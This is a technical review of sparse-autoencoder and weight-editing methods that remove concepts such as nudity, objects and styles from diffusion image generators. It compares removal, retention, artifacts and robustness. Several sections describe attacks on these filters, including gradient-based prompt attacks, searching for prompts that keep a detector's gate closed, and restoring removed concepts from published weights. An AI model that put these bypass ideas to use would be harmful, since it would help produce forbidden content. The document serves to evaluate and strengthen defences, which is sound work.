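SAEmnesia and SAEParate remove about as much of the target as the most aggressive weight edits, while keeping far more of everything else. SalUn, which fine-tunes only the weights most relevant to the target, removes less but does the least damage to styles. SEOT, which edits the text embedding, does poorly, but Concept Steerers might have done better. The table doesn't include negative prompts, so it can't show whether a user needs any of these methods.

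SAEmnesia's gain over SAeUron depends on which SAeUron results serve as the baseline. The SAeUron figures in the table come from Cassano and colleagues, who reran the public code. Cywiński and Deja themselves reported 84.23%, 90.05% and 76.78%, while Kim and colleagues list 78.82%, 95.47% and 95.58%. SAEmnesia's average over the three measures is 9.2 points higher than SAeUron's in the rerun, but only 1.6 points higher than SAeUron's in Kim and colleagues' list. Different steering strengths probably explain much of the variation in SAeUron's results, since a stronger edit removes more of the target but also damages more of the rest. SAEmnesia's own removal rate also varies with the random seed, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points.

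A more basic weakness of the removal rate is that it counts a picture as a successful removal whenever the classifier fails to recognise the target. If the target is a bear, a grey smear counts the same as a clean scene without a bear. The retention scores don't reveal this problem either, because they come mostly from prompts for other things.

Removing a combination is a harder test of selectivity. For example, the model should stop drawing dogs in cartoon style but continue to draw cartoon flowers and dogs in ink. Kim and colleagues report that SAeUron removed 63% of such combinations, but the classifier recognised the style in only 17% of pictures of other objects in the same style. SAEParate removed 94%, and the classifier recognised the style in 93% of the other pictures. Kim and colleagues also adapted SAEmnesia to the task. It removed 81% but kept the object in only 11% of pictures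 of the same object in other styles. SAEParate had an advantage because its training singled out the target combinations and gave near misses extra weight. In a test with less detailed labels, SAEParate removed golden retrievers completely and kept 77% of 13 other dog breeds, while SAeUron removed 75% of golden retrievers and kept 33% of the other breeds.

### Nudity on the I2P prompts

For nudity, both teams used Stable Diffusion 1.4, the I2P prompts and NudeNet at a threshold of 0.6. The counts below are of exposed body parts, including armpits, bellies and feet.

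| Control | Body parts detected | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 743 | 31.34 | 14.04 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium setting | 212 | 30.90 | 16.34 |
| MACE | 111 | 29.41 | 13.42 |
| SAeUron | 18 | 30.89 | 14.37 |
| SAEmnesia, one feature | 47 | 30.98 | 14.72 |
| SAEmnesia, two features | 9 | 30.98 | 14.72 |

SAeUron removes almost all nudity detections with little change in ordinary pictures. According to Cassano and colleagues, it edits 205 features to do so. SAEmnesia is meant to provide a single feature for nudity, but editing one feature leaves more than twice as many detections as SAeUron. Only the two-feature version does better. Cassano and colleagues suggest that nudity was too rare in the training data to concentrate in one feature. The training captions described everyday scenes, and only two prompts, "naked man" and "naked woman", supplied the concept.

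The difference between 9 and 18 detections in 4,703 pictures is too small to rank the methods, given how often NudeNet makes mistakes. Oddly, the two versions of SAEmnesia have identical CLIP and FID scores, although one multiplies a single feature by −49 and the other multiplies two features by −600. The researchers may have measured image quality only once, so the effect of the stronger setting on harmless pictures is uncertain.

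This comparison also leaves out a plain negative prompt. In Kim and Ghadiyaram's I2P test, a negative prompt removed about 96% of the nude pictures, so other methods have little room to improve on it for ordinary prompts.

SAEParate was tested on a narrower task, removing nudity of one sex while leaving the other alone. When the target was "naked woman", detections of exposed female breasts and genitalia fell from 340 to 89. SAeUron, retrained for the same task, left 253. The result supports Kim and colleagues' claim of fine-grained control, but a filter that leaves about a quarter of the detections would be a weak safety control.

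### Attacks on object removal

Cassano and colleagues attacked SAeUron and SAEmnesia with UnlearnDiffAtk, which took 40 steps to optimise five tokens added to the start of each prompt. Kim and colleagues ran the same attack on SAEParate. Both teams also adapted Ring-A-Bell to the benchmark's objects. This attack does not need access to the protected model. The table gives the removal rate before and after each attack.

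| Method | Before UnlearnDiffAtk | After | Before Ring-A-Bell | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 83.7% | 34.2% | 82.0% | 79.5% |
| SAEmnesia | 97.6% | 57.5% | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| SAEParate | 94.9% | 49.7% | 93.6% | 92.8% |

Ring-A-Bell barely affects any of them, while UnlearnDiffAtk brings the target back in 66% of cases for SAeUron and 43% for SAEmnesia, as judged by the classifier. Editing the denoiser therefore doesn't stop an attacker who can use its gradients. SAEmnesia is the most resistant. Cassano and colleagues suspect this is because a stronger bond between concept and feature is harder to disrupt, but they don't test this directly. SAEParate separates concepts more cleanly but does slightly worse under attack.

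Cywiński and Deja describe SAeUron as highly robust and report only a minimal drop under UnlearnDiffAtk in their main test. Their test on objects showed a large drop, which they attribute mostly to the way the attack counts success. The classifier must choose one of the benchmark's objects even when the picture shows none, and the attack succeeds as soon as the classifier chooses the target. A classifier that guessed at random among 20 objects would have an 87% chance of naming the target at least once in 40 independent tries. Successive pictures from one attack are not independent, so the real effect must be smaller, but it could still be large.

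As further evidence, they measured how closely the pictures matched the name of the target object. The average CLIP similarity was 0.233 before the attack and 0.240 after a successful one, which suggests that the object rarely returned. This supports their explanation, but CLIP scores are coarse, and there is no reference score for pictures that clearly show the object. Having people look at the attacked pictures could settle whether the object returned. The attacks also targeted objects such as bears and sandwiches, so they provide little evidence of how well either method would resist attacks aimed at producing nudity.

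### A strength for every concept

For each object, SAeUron needs a multiplier and a number of features. Cassano and colleagues count 7 possible multipliers and 30 possible numbers of features, which makes 210 combinations to test. SAEmnesia always uses one feature per object, so only the 7 multipliers need testing. This accounts for the 96.67% reduction in search that the paper claims. However, SAEmnesia first needs additional training with labels, and the reduction doesn't fully carry over to nudity, which needed a second feature and a multiplier far outside the range of −1 to −20 used for objects.

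The search for SAeUron's settings also gives unstable results. Cywiński and Deja and the later team each published multipliers for all 20 objects, but the two lists agree only on fishes and flowers. For waterfalls, one list has −1 and the other −30. Some of the difference may come from different numbers of selected features, but a developer could hardly have predicted either value from the feature's name.

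SAEmnesia's multipliers (γ) for objects average −6.6, compared with −21.3 for SAeUron in the same study. This doesn't prove that SAEmnesia's edits are gentler, because the formula multiplies γ by the feature's average value on the concept. SAEmnesia's training raises that value, so a smaller multiplier can produce an equally large change. A test that used the same multiplier for every object gives better evidence. SAEmnesia scored higher than SAeUron across the whole range of multipliers and its scores varied less, so a poor choice of multiplier does less harm.

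Once a developer has found the settings, the methods slow image generation only slightly. Cywiński and Deja report that SAeUron adds 10% to generation time, while the two later studies measured an increase of 2–3%.

### New concepts and long lists

A negative prompt can name a new concept immediately, but a developer using an autoencoder must find an existing feature that matches it or train again. Cywiński and Deja tested SAeUron on unfamiliar concepts by training its autoencoder on only 25 of the 50 styles. SAeUron removed 99.8% of the styles it was trained on but only 51.0% of the unfamiliar ones, and it kept only 67.4% of the other unfamiliar styles. With the same kind of split, SAEmnesia removed 53.1% of the unfamiliar styles, so its labels help very little with unlabeled concepts. SAEParate removed 72.6% but kept only 68.5% of the others. The image generator could draw all 50 styles,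 so the weakness is in the autoencoder.

A safety control also has to block many concepts at once, and the effects of the edits accumulate. When Cassano and colleagues removed nine objects together, SAEmnesia's removal rate was 92.4% and SAeUron's was 64%, but the average of the two retention scores fell to 60.9% for SAEmnesia and 48.4% for SAeUron. When Kim and colleagues removed five objects, SAeUron removed nearly all of what it was supposed to, but its retention fell from 97.9% after the first object to 5.0% after the fifth. SAEParate still retained 87.7%, with removal rates between 67% and 98% for the individual objects. The two results for SAeUron probably differ because the teams chose different strengths for the edits. Tuning the settings for one object at a time does not ensure that they will work well together.

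## Using sparse features to detect a concept without editing them

SAeUron and SAEmnesia use the same features both to find a concept in the denoiser's activations and to remove it. *Look But Don't Touch* (Cassano et al.), which shares three authors with SAEmnesia, examines these two uses separately. It finds that the features locate a concept well, but that changing them often ruins the picture. Its alternative uses the features only to detect the concept.

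### How far steering pushes the activations

The researchers examined four autoencoders: those of SAeUron and SAEmnesia, one that Surkov and colleagues trained for SDXL Turbo, and G-SAE, a design from language-model research that also ties features to labelled concepts. For each of the 20 UnlearnCanvas objects, they generated a picture with and without steering and recorded the activations wherever the autoencoder detected the object. The table shows how many steered activations fell outside the range of the unsteered ones at each method's median steering strength. The last column gives the share of edited pictures with visible artifacts.

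| Autoencoder | Single values out of range | Vector lengths out of range | Pictures with artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6% | 51.3% | 57.0% |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0% | 44.7% | 49.8% |
| G-SAE | 18.8% | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| SDXL Turbo | 83.7% | 100% | 61.0% |

Without any edit, artifacts appeared in 2% of pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1% of those from SDXL Turbo. Unsteered activation vectors have a length of around 100, while some steered ones reach 1,000.

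These numbers fit the explanation that out-of-distribution activations cause the artifacts, but they don't prove it. Nearly all of G-SAE's steered vectors have an abnormal length, yet G-SAE has the lowest artifact rate. A better test keeps the detection the same and changes only what happens afterwards.

### Patch Embedding Replacement

Each location in the denoiser's activations corresponds to a small patch of the picture. Patch Embedding Replacement marks a patch if any of the concept's features exceeds its average value at that denoising step. It also marks the patches next to it, because traces of an object spread beyond its outline. It then overwrites every marked patch with a copy of a randomly chosen unmarked one:

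x_new(marked patch) = x(random unmarked patch)

In the toy example, suppose one patch shows a nude person, with activation (2.6, 0.8), and another shows landscape, with activation (0.3, 0). The nudity feature is 0.9 in the first patch, above its average of 0.5, so the method overwrites (2.6, 0.8) with (0.3, 0). SAeUron with a multiplier of −20 would have produced (−8.74, −14.32). The denoiser computed the copied vector itself, though for a different patch. If the detector marks every patch, the method has no unmarked patch to copy from and uses random noise instead.

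The developer no longer has to search for a steering strength, but the results depend heavily on the width of the margin. With SAeUron's features and no margin, the method removed 49.1% of the target objects. A margin of one patch raised this to 85.4%. With SAEmnesia's features, a second patch of margin raised removal from 91.4% to 93.9%, but the share of other objects that the classifier recognised fell from 91.9% to 85.2%. The margin can only be set in whole patches, so it gives much coarser control than a steering strength.

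Copying the nearest unmarked patch worked much worse than copying a random one. In one comparison, it removed 59.5% of the targets, while random copying removed 77.8%. Patches close to an object probably still contain some of it.

### Fewer artifacts, with exceptions

The next table compares steering with replacement on UnlearnCanvas, using the same features for both.

| Autoencoder | Edit | Target removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept | Artifacts |
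|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | Steering | 87.2% | 85.6% | 74.1% | 57.0% |
| | Replacement | 85.4% | 81.1% | 86.6% | 16.3% |
| SAEmnesia | Steering | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | 49.8% |
| | Replacement | 91.4% | 91.9% | 98.0% | 15.5% |
| G-SAE | Steering | 78.1% | 96.1% | 95.6% | 43.1% |
| | Replacement | 94.0% | 96.1% | 95.9% | 22.5% |
| SDXL Turbo | Steering | 13.9% | 85.6% | – | 61.0% |
| | Replacement | 14.4% | 86.1% | – | 8.0% |

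Artifacts fall sharply in all four cases, which supports the claim that the steering causes most of the damage. SDXL Turbo has the lowest artifact rate, but its result is the least useful for judging a safety control. The classifier still recognised the target in about 86% of its pictures, so most of the pictures without artifacts still show the forbidden object.

The vision-language model Qwen2-VL counted the artifacts. Cassano and colleagues prompted it to reject pictures with large blobs, a nearly uniform colour or a ghostly silhouette, and to accept abstract or noisy ones if the style was consistent. These rules describe the typical damage from steering, but a patchwork of copied background could pass even if it made little sense as a picture.

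Eighteen annotators judged 150 pictures and found artifacts in 90.7% of SAEmnesia's steered pictures, 10.0% of those made with replacement, and none from the unmodified model. On the same pictures, Qwen2-VL flagged artifacts in 39.5%, 14.0% and 10.0%, respectively. The ranking is the same, but Qwen2-VL missed more than half of the SAEmnesia pictures in which the annotators found artifacts.

In a second study, 26 people compared SAEmnesia's steered pictures with the replacement versions. They preferred one picture in 927 of 1,183 judgments, and chose the replacement in 885 of those (95.5%). They called both pictures bad in 231 judgments, nearly a fifth of the total, and both good in only 25. The study didn't include any other removal method.

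The improvement also depends on the object. With SAeUron's features, artifacts fell from 98.0% to 3.9% for birds and from 74.5% to 5.9% for bears. For dogs they fell only from 56.9% to 52.9%, and for humans they stayed at 31.4%. The researchers attribute these differences to how well the features detect each object. A poor detector marks the wrong patches, so replacing them damages the wrong part of the picture. The result for humans is particularly relevant to nudity, where the model must keep the person and change only what is exposed.

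### Is steering always this destructive?

Steering in a different part of the denoiser can do much less damage. *ESSI* (Baker, 2026) also used the SDXL Turbo autoencoders and compared several ways of choosing features. With SAeUron's selection method, steering at one block removed 93.7% of the targets, while the classifier still recognised 98.3% of the other objects. The FID between edited and unedited pictures was 15.1. At the block that Cassano and colleagues used, the same procedure gave an FID of 59.6, and the average of removal and retention was 79.8%, compared with 96.0% at the first block.

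The two studies also edited the activations differently. Baker scaled the selected features and subtracted only the resulting change from the activation, so the edit was smaller where a feature was weak. Cassano and colleagues moved every marked patch in SDXL Turbo by the same amount along the feature direction. The choice of block and the edit rule probably both contributed to the difference in removal rates, 93.7% and 13.9%.

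This suggests that the 61% artifact rate for SDXL Turbo came partly from a poor choice of block. Steering at the better block may still produce artifacts, which Baker didn't count. Only 50 of the 1,000 prompts behind each FID score name the target, so even badly damaged pictures of the target would have a limited effect on the score. The removal rate doesn't reveal such damage either.

Baker also tried to set the steering strength without generating any pictures. The method picks the weakest edit that stops a simple classifier on the activations from detecting the concept in at least 95% of the patches where it was detected before. This takes thousands of times less compute than SAeUron's search, but with SAeUron's features it removed only 72.2% of the targets. Later layers and the prompt can restore a concept that the classifier no longer detects at the edited block.

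### Nudity and attacks

On the I2P prompts, replacement reduced the number of exposed body parts detected with SAEmnesia from 47 to 27 when using one feature, and from 9 to 7 when using two. With SAeUron's features, the count rose slightly, from 18 to 21. These changes are all small compared with the 743 detections for the unmodified model.

Cassano and colleagues found artifacts in 98% of SAEmnesia's pictures after nudity removal, and in 39.7% after replacement. SAEmnesia's CLIP score and FID, measured on everyday captions, had suggested almost no damage. Evidently, when a prompt triggers the edit, it can ruin almost the whole picture without affecting either score. Even with replacement, artifacts are common enough that a user is often not much better off than with a refusal.

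Replacement doesn't make the model harder to attack. After UnlearnDiffAtk, SAeUron's removal rate was 28.3% with replacement and 34.2% with steering, and SAEmnesia's was 56.2% with replacement and 57.5% with steering. The SAEmnesia paper describes its result as an improvement because the attack lowered removal by 34.9 points with replacement, compared with 40.1 with steering. But SAEmnesia's removal rate with replacement was lower before the attack, at 91.1% compared with 97.6%, and still slightly lower after it.

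A more specialised attack might do even better than UnlearnDiffAtk, which relies on gradients and gets none from the mask that decides which patches to overwrite, because the mask is either on or off. An attacker who knows the method could instead search for prompts that keep the concept's features just below their averages. The denoiser would then draw the object with no patch replaced.

### Checking the prompt before editing it

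A system can also use detection to decide whether to edit anything. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (Tian, Nan and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that does this, called Interpret-then-Deactivate. Like Concept Steerers, it works on the text embedding, but it leaves most prompts unchanged.

The autoencoder reads layer 8 of the text encoder and has 524,288 features, of which 64 can be active for each token. To select features for a target such as Bill Clinton, the method takes those that respond most strongly to any token of the name. It then discards every feature that is also prominent in a set of harmless concepts:

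features to edit = features of the target − features of all harmless concepts

A feature for "man" would drop out at this stage. To remove several targets, the method combines their lists, which requires no further training.

For each prompt, the method multiplies the selected features by a negative number, such as −2, and decodes the result into an edited embedding ê. It then compares ê with the original embedding e:

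difference = ‖e − ê‖²

A prompt about the target activates the selected features, so multiplying them changes the prompt's embedding a lot. For other prompts, the edited and original embeddings differ little, apart from the usual reconstruction error. The method passes on the edited embedding if it detects the target and the original one if it doesn't. The paper's printed formula assigns 1 to small differences, so 1 must mean "harmless" for the rest of the method to make sense.

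In the toy autoencoder, this test catches the nude prompt but misses a disguised one. A multiplier of −2 moves the nude prompt from (2.6, 0.8) to (0.82, −1.44), a squared difference of 8.19. The difference for the clothed person at (2.0, 0) is only 0.01, so a threshold of 1 separates the two. But a disguised prompt at (2.0, 0.16) activates the nudity feature at 0.1. Its difference is 0.22, below the threshold, so it reaches the denoiser unedited.

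Passing on the original embedding also avoids the reconstruction error. Mansi and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on SDXL Turbo's text embeddings and found that reconstruction distorted the picture even when they changed no feature, even though the reconstructed embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the original. They published one example, a prompt about a melting clock.

### Results of the gated method

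Tian and colleagues removed 50 celebrities at once from Stable Diffusion 1.4. A celebrity detector then recognised none of the 50, but it still recognised 89.1% of pictures of 100 other celebrities. The pictures of those other celebrities were statistically indistinguishable from the unmodified model's. The same held when they removed 100 artistic styles. By contrast, in the test by Kim and colleagues, SAeUron's retention collapsed after it removed five objects.

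The perfect result on other celebrities is limited evidence, because their names were in the autoencoder's training data and the researchers also used them as the harmless concepts when selecting features. Ten thousand prompts from real Stable Diffusion users provide better evidence, because they were not used in training for this test. On these prompts, the FID between the pictures with and without the control was 0.91. The closest competitor, a trained module called CPE, scored 4.18, and MACE scored 11.10.

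The researchers also tested the gate alone, with its threshold set so that it caught every target prompt. At that threshold, it classified more than 95% of the real users' prompts as harmless, so fewer than 5% would be edited unnecessarily. The gate missed no target prompts because the researchers chose the threshold to ensure this, and the result applies only to prompts that name the celebrity or artist in a standard sentence. The test did not measure how often a new description of the same person would get through.

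For nudity, the method left 18 detected body parts on the I2P prompts, the same total as SAeUron. Ten of the 18 were male genitalia, more than the seven NudeNet found in the unmodified model's pictures. The CLIP score on everyday captions fell from 31.02 to 30.42 but didn't change in the celebrity test, so the nudity gate probably lets the edit affect some harmless captions.

Under UnlearnDiffAtk, 12.6% of attacks on the nudity filter succeeded, compared with 21.1% for AdvUnlearn, a weight edit trained against attacks, and 66.9% for MACE. The comparison may not be entirely fair, because the researchers seem to have tested their own method on a different set of prompts. The percentages for all the other methods correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 142 prompts, but 12.61% doesn't. The researchers also don't say whether the attack could optimise against the gate. If it treated the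 edit as always on, it didn't search for prompts that keep the gate closed, which would be the easiest way to bypass the filter.

### What a gate gains and loses

A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Let m be the share of harmful prompts that the detector misses, r the share of detected prompts for which the edit fails, and f the share of harmless prompts that trigger the edit by mistake. If every missed prompt produces a forbidden picture, then

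harmful prompts that succeed = m + (1 − m) · r

harmless prompts edited = f

A control that is always on misses no harmful prompts (m = 0) but edits every harmless one (f = 1). Suppose its edit fails on 4% of harmful prompts. Adding a gate with m = 10% and f = 5% leaves 95% of harmless prompts unedited, but it raises the share of harmful prompts that succeed from 4% to 13.6%. A better edit can't bring that share below 10%, because the edit isn't applied to prompts the gate misses. The real rate may be lower, since some missed prompts will produce harmless pictures.

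This drawback may be why Counterfactual Feature Steering, which also acts only on what it detects, let through more MMA-Diffusion prompts than Concept Steerers did. A developer can lower the threshold to catch more disguised prompts, but more harmless prompts will also trigger the edit, as with any safety classifier.

When the detector fires, the developer could also refuse the request, which sets r to zero and needs no steering strength. Editing is preferable mainly when false alarms are common, because a user with a harmless request then gets a slightly altered picture instead of none. That benefit requires the edit to leave a usable picture, and the artifact rates for nudity removal suggest that current edits often don't.

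The gate's position also affects what it can detect. A check on the text embedding runs once, and Tian and colleagues report that it adds only 0.22% to the generation time, but it can't detect nudity that the prompt doesn't reveal. *DSS* (2026) describes how adversarial or compositional prompts can express a concept so indirectly that it becomes visible only as denoising amplifies it. Patch Embedding Replacement can catch such cases because it checks every location at every denoising step, but its early detections are scattered and settle on the object only as the image forms.

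Neither kind of gate requires a sparse autoencoder. *Semantic Surgery* (2025) estimates how strongly a target concept is present in the text embedding and subtracts a vector scaled to that estimate. It then checks the image for remnants of the concept and, if it finds any, strengthens the erasure during denoising. This second check can catch some of what the prompt check misses, but it requires extra computation for each image.

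## Newer image models and published weights: SafeDIG and ConceptACP

The denoiser controls described so far all run on U-Nets and keep the autoencoder as a separate module during generation. Newer generators such as Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use diffusion transformers instead of U-Nets. SafeDIG, from May 2026, applies sparse features to these transformers. Anyone who downloads a model can also delete a separate autoencoder module, and Cywiński and Deja acknowledge that SAeUron is practical only where users have no direct access to the model. ConceptACP, from October 2026, uses sparse features to change the model's weights and then discards the autoencoder.

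### Where SafeDIG intervenes

In a U-Net, the text vectors stay the same from layer to layer, whereas in Flux the layers change both text and image tokens. The earlier "double-stream" blocks keep text and image tokens in separate sequences that exchange information, and the later "single-stream" blocks join them into one sequence. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, which introduces SafeDIG, argues that harmful meaning starts in the text, attaches to parts of the picture in the double-stream blocks, and ends up mixed with texture and layout in the single-stream blocks.

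An autoencoder could sit in the text encoder, in a double-stream block or in a single-stream block. SafeDIG scores these positions before training, using pairs of prompts. The researchers rewrite each harmful prompt into a harmless one with the same subject, scene and style, and subtract the harmful prompt's activation from the harmless one's. This gives a difference d at each position, and the score is

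score = α · S_sem + ρ · S_bind + η · S_stab − ξ · C

S_sem is the average cosine between d and the text embedding of the harm's name, and S_bind is the average cosine between d and the image tokens. S_stab is high if an edit has similar effects across prompts and denoising steps. C is a penalty that grows with the size of the activation, the running time and the strength of the edit. The four weights add up to 1. SafeDIG computes the score for every combination of position and type of edit, and uses the combination with the highest score.

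S_sem and S_bind may give the router little useful information. The researchers multiply d by a fixed matrix before comparing it with a text embedding, and their settings list a random seed for that matrix. If the matrix is random, the coordinates of the two vectors are unrelated, and a high cosine similarity wouldn't show that the vectors share a meaning.

### A frozen encoder for a new harm

SafeDIG is meant to extend to harms that its autoencoder was not originally trained on. The researchers treated six of the seven I2P categories as known harms and sexual content as the new one. They trained an autoencoder on the differences d from the six known categories, froze its encoder, and retrained only the decoder on a small sexual-content set of 64 or 256 examples. A fifth of the data in this stage came from the known harms, to keep the decoder from drifting too far.

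Retraining the decoder can move the nudity direction in the toy autoencoder away from (0.6, 0.8), but the feature will still respond to the same inputs because the encoder is frozen. Freezing the encoder protects the existing features from overfitting to a few examples. It also stops the autoencoder from learning to detect anything new, so a new harm has to activate features it already has.

### Blend and Repel

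SafeDIG has two ways of editing an activation a:

Blend: a′ = (1 − β)a + βâ

Repel: a′ = a − γ(â_harm − a)

The vector â is the adapted autoencoder's full reconstruction, and â_harm is a reconstruction from the harmful features alone.

In the toy example, the nude prompt's activation is (2.6, 0.8) and its reconstruction is (2.44, 0.72). At β = 0.2, the default on Flux, Blend barely changes the activation, to (2.57, 0.78). Blend removes only what the autoencoder fails to reproduce, so with a perfect autoencoder it would do nothing. SafeDIG relies on its autoencoder to rebuild activations in a safer form because the autoencoder learned from differences that point from harmful to safe. During generation, however, the user supplies only one prompt, so the autoencoder receives a whole activation instead of a difference.

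With γ = 0.2 and â_harm = (0.54, 0.72), Repel moves the nude prompt to (3.01, 0.82) and slightly raises the nudity feature it is meant to suppress, from 0.90 to 0.92. This happens because the formula stretches the whole activation by a factor of 1 + γ before it subtracts the harmful part. The "person" feature rises more, from 1.9 to 2.3, so nudity shrinks only in relative terms. That may be enough in a transformer, whose layers normalise their input. An appendix gives a different version of Repel, which pushes the activation away from the full reconstruction instead of the harmful part.

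### Unsafe rates on Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5

The researchers generated ten pictures for each of the 4,703 I2P prompts and counted a picture as unsafe if NudeNet or Q16 flagged it. The per-image rate is the share of all pictures that are unsafe. The per-prompt rate is the share of prompts with at least one unsafe picture among the ten, so it is never lower than the per-image rate. EraseDiff is a fine-tuning method.

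| Control | Flux.1 Dev, per prompt | Flux.1 Dev, per image | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, per prompt | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.97% | 24.74% | 77.79% | 45.71% |
| SAFREE | 61.34% | 30.06% | 67.00% | 36.76% |
| SAeUron | 57.31% | 21.02% | 84.11% | 39.64% |
| EraseDiff | 53.81% | 23.66% | 75.30% | 45.05% |
| ESD | 58.47% | 23.05% | 64.81% | 35.90% |
| SafeDIG | 38.01% | 11.51% | 55.36% | 25.69% |

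SafeDIG has the lowest rates on both models and cuts the per-image rate by about half. It is still far from a reliable filter, since more than half of the prompts produce an unsafe picture within ten tries on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The improvement also varies by category: on Flux, the per-prompt rate fell from 55.26% to 32.43% for illegal activity, but only from 57.14% to 51.34% for hate.

SAeUron lowers the per-image rate slightly but raises the per-prompt rate. This can happen when an edit spreads unsafe pictures over more prompts. Suppose one prompt gives ten unsafe pictures out of ten and another gives none, so both rates are 50%. If an edit changes this to four out of ten for each prompt, the per-image rate falls to 40% while the per-prompt rate rises to 100%. False alarms on damaged pictures could have the same effect.

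These rates cover seven kinds of harm and two detectors, so they can't be compared with the nudity scores for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Even the per-image rate for sexual prompts, which SafeDIG reduced on Flux from 16.49% to 7.98%, isn't comparable, because an image also counts as unsafe if Q16 flags something else in it, such as blood.

### How much do the sparse features contribute?

The researchers tested parts of the method separately. They tested adapted autoencoders at fixed positions in Flux without the router, and the router without an autoencoder.

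| Version | Per prompt | Per image |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected Flux | 53.97% | 24.74% |
| Autoencoder in the text encoder | 56.03% | 20.51% |
| Autoencoder in a double-stream block | 54.28% | 18.93% |
| Autoencoder in a single-stream block | 60.11% | 24.40% |
| Router without an autoencoder | 46.46% | 16.86% |
| Complete SafeDIG | 38.01% | 11.51% |

The double-stream block is the best fixed position, as the researchers argue. But none of the three fixed autoencoders lowers the per-prompt rate, and the router without an autoencoder does better than all of them. This is puzzling because a router that only chooses where and how to edit should have no effect when there is no edit to apply, yet it accounts for about 60% of SafeDIG's reduction in the per-image rate.

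One possible explanation is a routing score, described in an appendix, that compares the prompt with a list of harmful concepts. A rule then allows the prompt, cleans it up or drops it. If the experiments used this rule, a large part of SafeDIG's gain comes from filtering prompts, and the comparison with SAeUron, which has no such filter, partly reflects that difference. The complete method still does clearly better than the router alone, so the autoencoder seems to add something.

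Putting the autoencoder in the wrong block can make the model less safe. When the researchers repeated the experiment with violence as the new harm, an autoencoder in the single-stream block raised the per-prompt rate for violence from 51.96% to 70.59%. In the double-stream block, it left the per-prompt rate almost unchanged at 51.54% but lowered the per-image rate from 23.65% to 17.90%.

The evidence that SafeDIG resists attacks is weak. After the researchers adapted the double-stream decoder to prompts from MMA-Diffusion, the per-image rate on those prompts fell from 15.49% to 13.32%, but the per-prompt rate rose from 46.34% to 52.05%. They used the dataset's "target prompt" entries, which, judging by the name, are the explicit requests that the attack's disguised prompts are meant to imitate, not the disguised prompts. They also didn't optimise an attack against SafeDIG.

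Diffusion transformers can also be steered without sparse features. *SHIFT* learns steering vectors and applies them at selected layers and denoising steps. *SafeRoPE* (2026) finds that unsafe meanings concentrate in a few directions within individual attention heads, and rotates the vectors there. SafeDIG's comparison does not include either method or a negative prompt.

### Hosted services and downloadable weights

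Xiahou and colleagues designed ConceptACP for both hosted services and downloadable weights. A separate autoencoder, like a safety classifier, can work in a hosted service but offers almost no protection once the model's weights are public.

The threat model for downloadable weights covers simple attacks, such as removing a module, but excludes attackers who change the weights. Someone with a few hundred pictures and a graphics card could try to retrain the model on the removed concept. If the unedited model is also public, as SDXL-Turbo is, an attacker can download that instead or copy its original block into the edited version. A permanent edit is therefore useful mainly to a developer who has not yet released the original model.

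Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024), in *ConceptPrune*, had already argued for permanent edits, and they used ordinary neurons instead of sparse features. Their method looks at the feed-forward layers of the denoiser, where each weight connects a neuron j to an output i. It rates each weight by

importance(i, j) = |W(i, j)| · ‖h(j)‖

where h(j) collects the neuron's activations over a set of prompts. The researchers compute this once for prompts with the concept ("a cat in Van Gogh style") and once for matching prompts without it ("a cat"). They set a weight to zero if it ranks near the top for the first set and has a higher importance there than for the second. Combining the results from the first ten or so denoising steps is usually enough.

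ConceptPrune needs no training and removes about 0.12% of the model's weights. It reduced the number of I2P prompts that produced nudity from 796 to 47. It is less precise with closely related concepts, since removing one dog breed also removed a few others.

### How ConceptACP works

ConceptACP starts with the four autoencoders that Surkov and colleagues published for SDXL-Turbo. It scores every feature with SAeUron's formula, using 50 prompts per concept, and selects the block with the highest-scoring feature. It then keeps the features in that block that score at least 20% of the maximum. For nudity, it keeps two features, in the block that mainly handles composition. It keeps eight for churches and nine for parachutes, perhaps because these objects have many visual parts.

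The method then builds training targets. It runs the original model once and records what enters and leaves the chosen block. For prompts with the concept, it encodes the block's update and multiplies each selected feature by a negative number:

z_new(j) = a · (s(j) / s_max) · z(j)

target output = block input + W_dec z_new + b

Here s(j) is the feature's score, s_max is the highest score, and a sets the strength, for example −8 for nudity. The other features keep their values. For prompts without the concept, the target is the block's original output.

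Finally, the researchers fine-tune the block until it produces these targets on its own:

loss = error on prompts with the concept + λ · error on other prompts

The error is the squared distance between the block's output and its target. Because the inputs and targets are stored, training doesn't run the rest of the model. This cuts the time for 100 passes over the data from 1,250 to 670 seconds, and a faster number format cuts it to under three minutes. The finished model has no autoencoder and runs at its original speed.

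The edit is just as strong when it is moved into the weights. If the toy activation (2.6, 0.8) is the block's update, its nudity feature of 0.9 becomes −7.2, and the decoded update is (−2.42, −5.76). The block then learns to produce this out-of-distribution vector. The targets also contain the autoencoder's reconstruction error, while SAeUron avoids this by adding the error back. Xiahou and colleagues report that strengths near −10 visibly damage pictures, and that ConceptACP sometimes removes the whole person when used to remove nudity.

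Developers also still have to search for a strength, *a*. For parachutes, the researchers used *a* = −5 on SDXL-Turbo and *a* = −120 on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Developers can easily remove several concepts that belong to different blocks by combining the edited blocks. But when churches and parachutes shared a block, removing both lowered the success rate for churches from 80% to 64%.

### Retests of SAeUron on other models

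Xiahou and colleagues compared five methods on nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes. The table gives the average share of pictures in which a classifier no longer found the target, followed by FID. They computed FID between the original and edited models' pictures for prompts without the target, so it measures damage to unrelated pictures. The number of pictures differs between models, so FID is comparable only within a column.

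| Method | SDXL-Turbo, four steps | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 28.2% / 37.5 | 41.6% / 81.0 | 73.3% / 87.0 |
| UCE | 31.7% / 25.0 | 45.0% / 96.7 | 66.2% / 65.1 |
| ConceptPrune | 45.0% / 37.4 | 77.9% / 197.3 | 51.3% / 81.1 |
| SAeUron | 22.9% / 27.8 | 42.1% / 47.4 | 97.4% / 266.8 |
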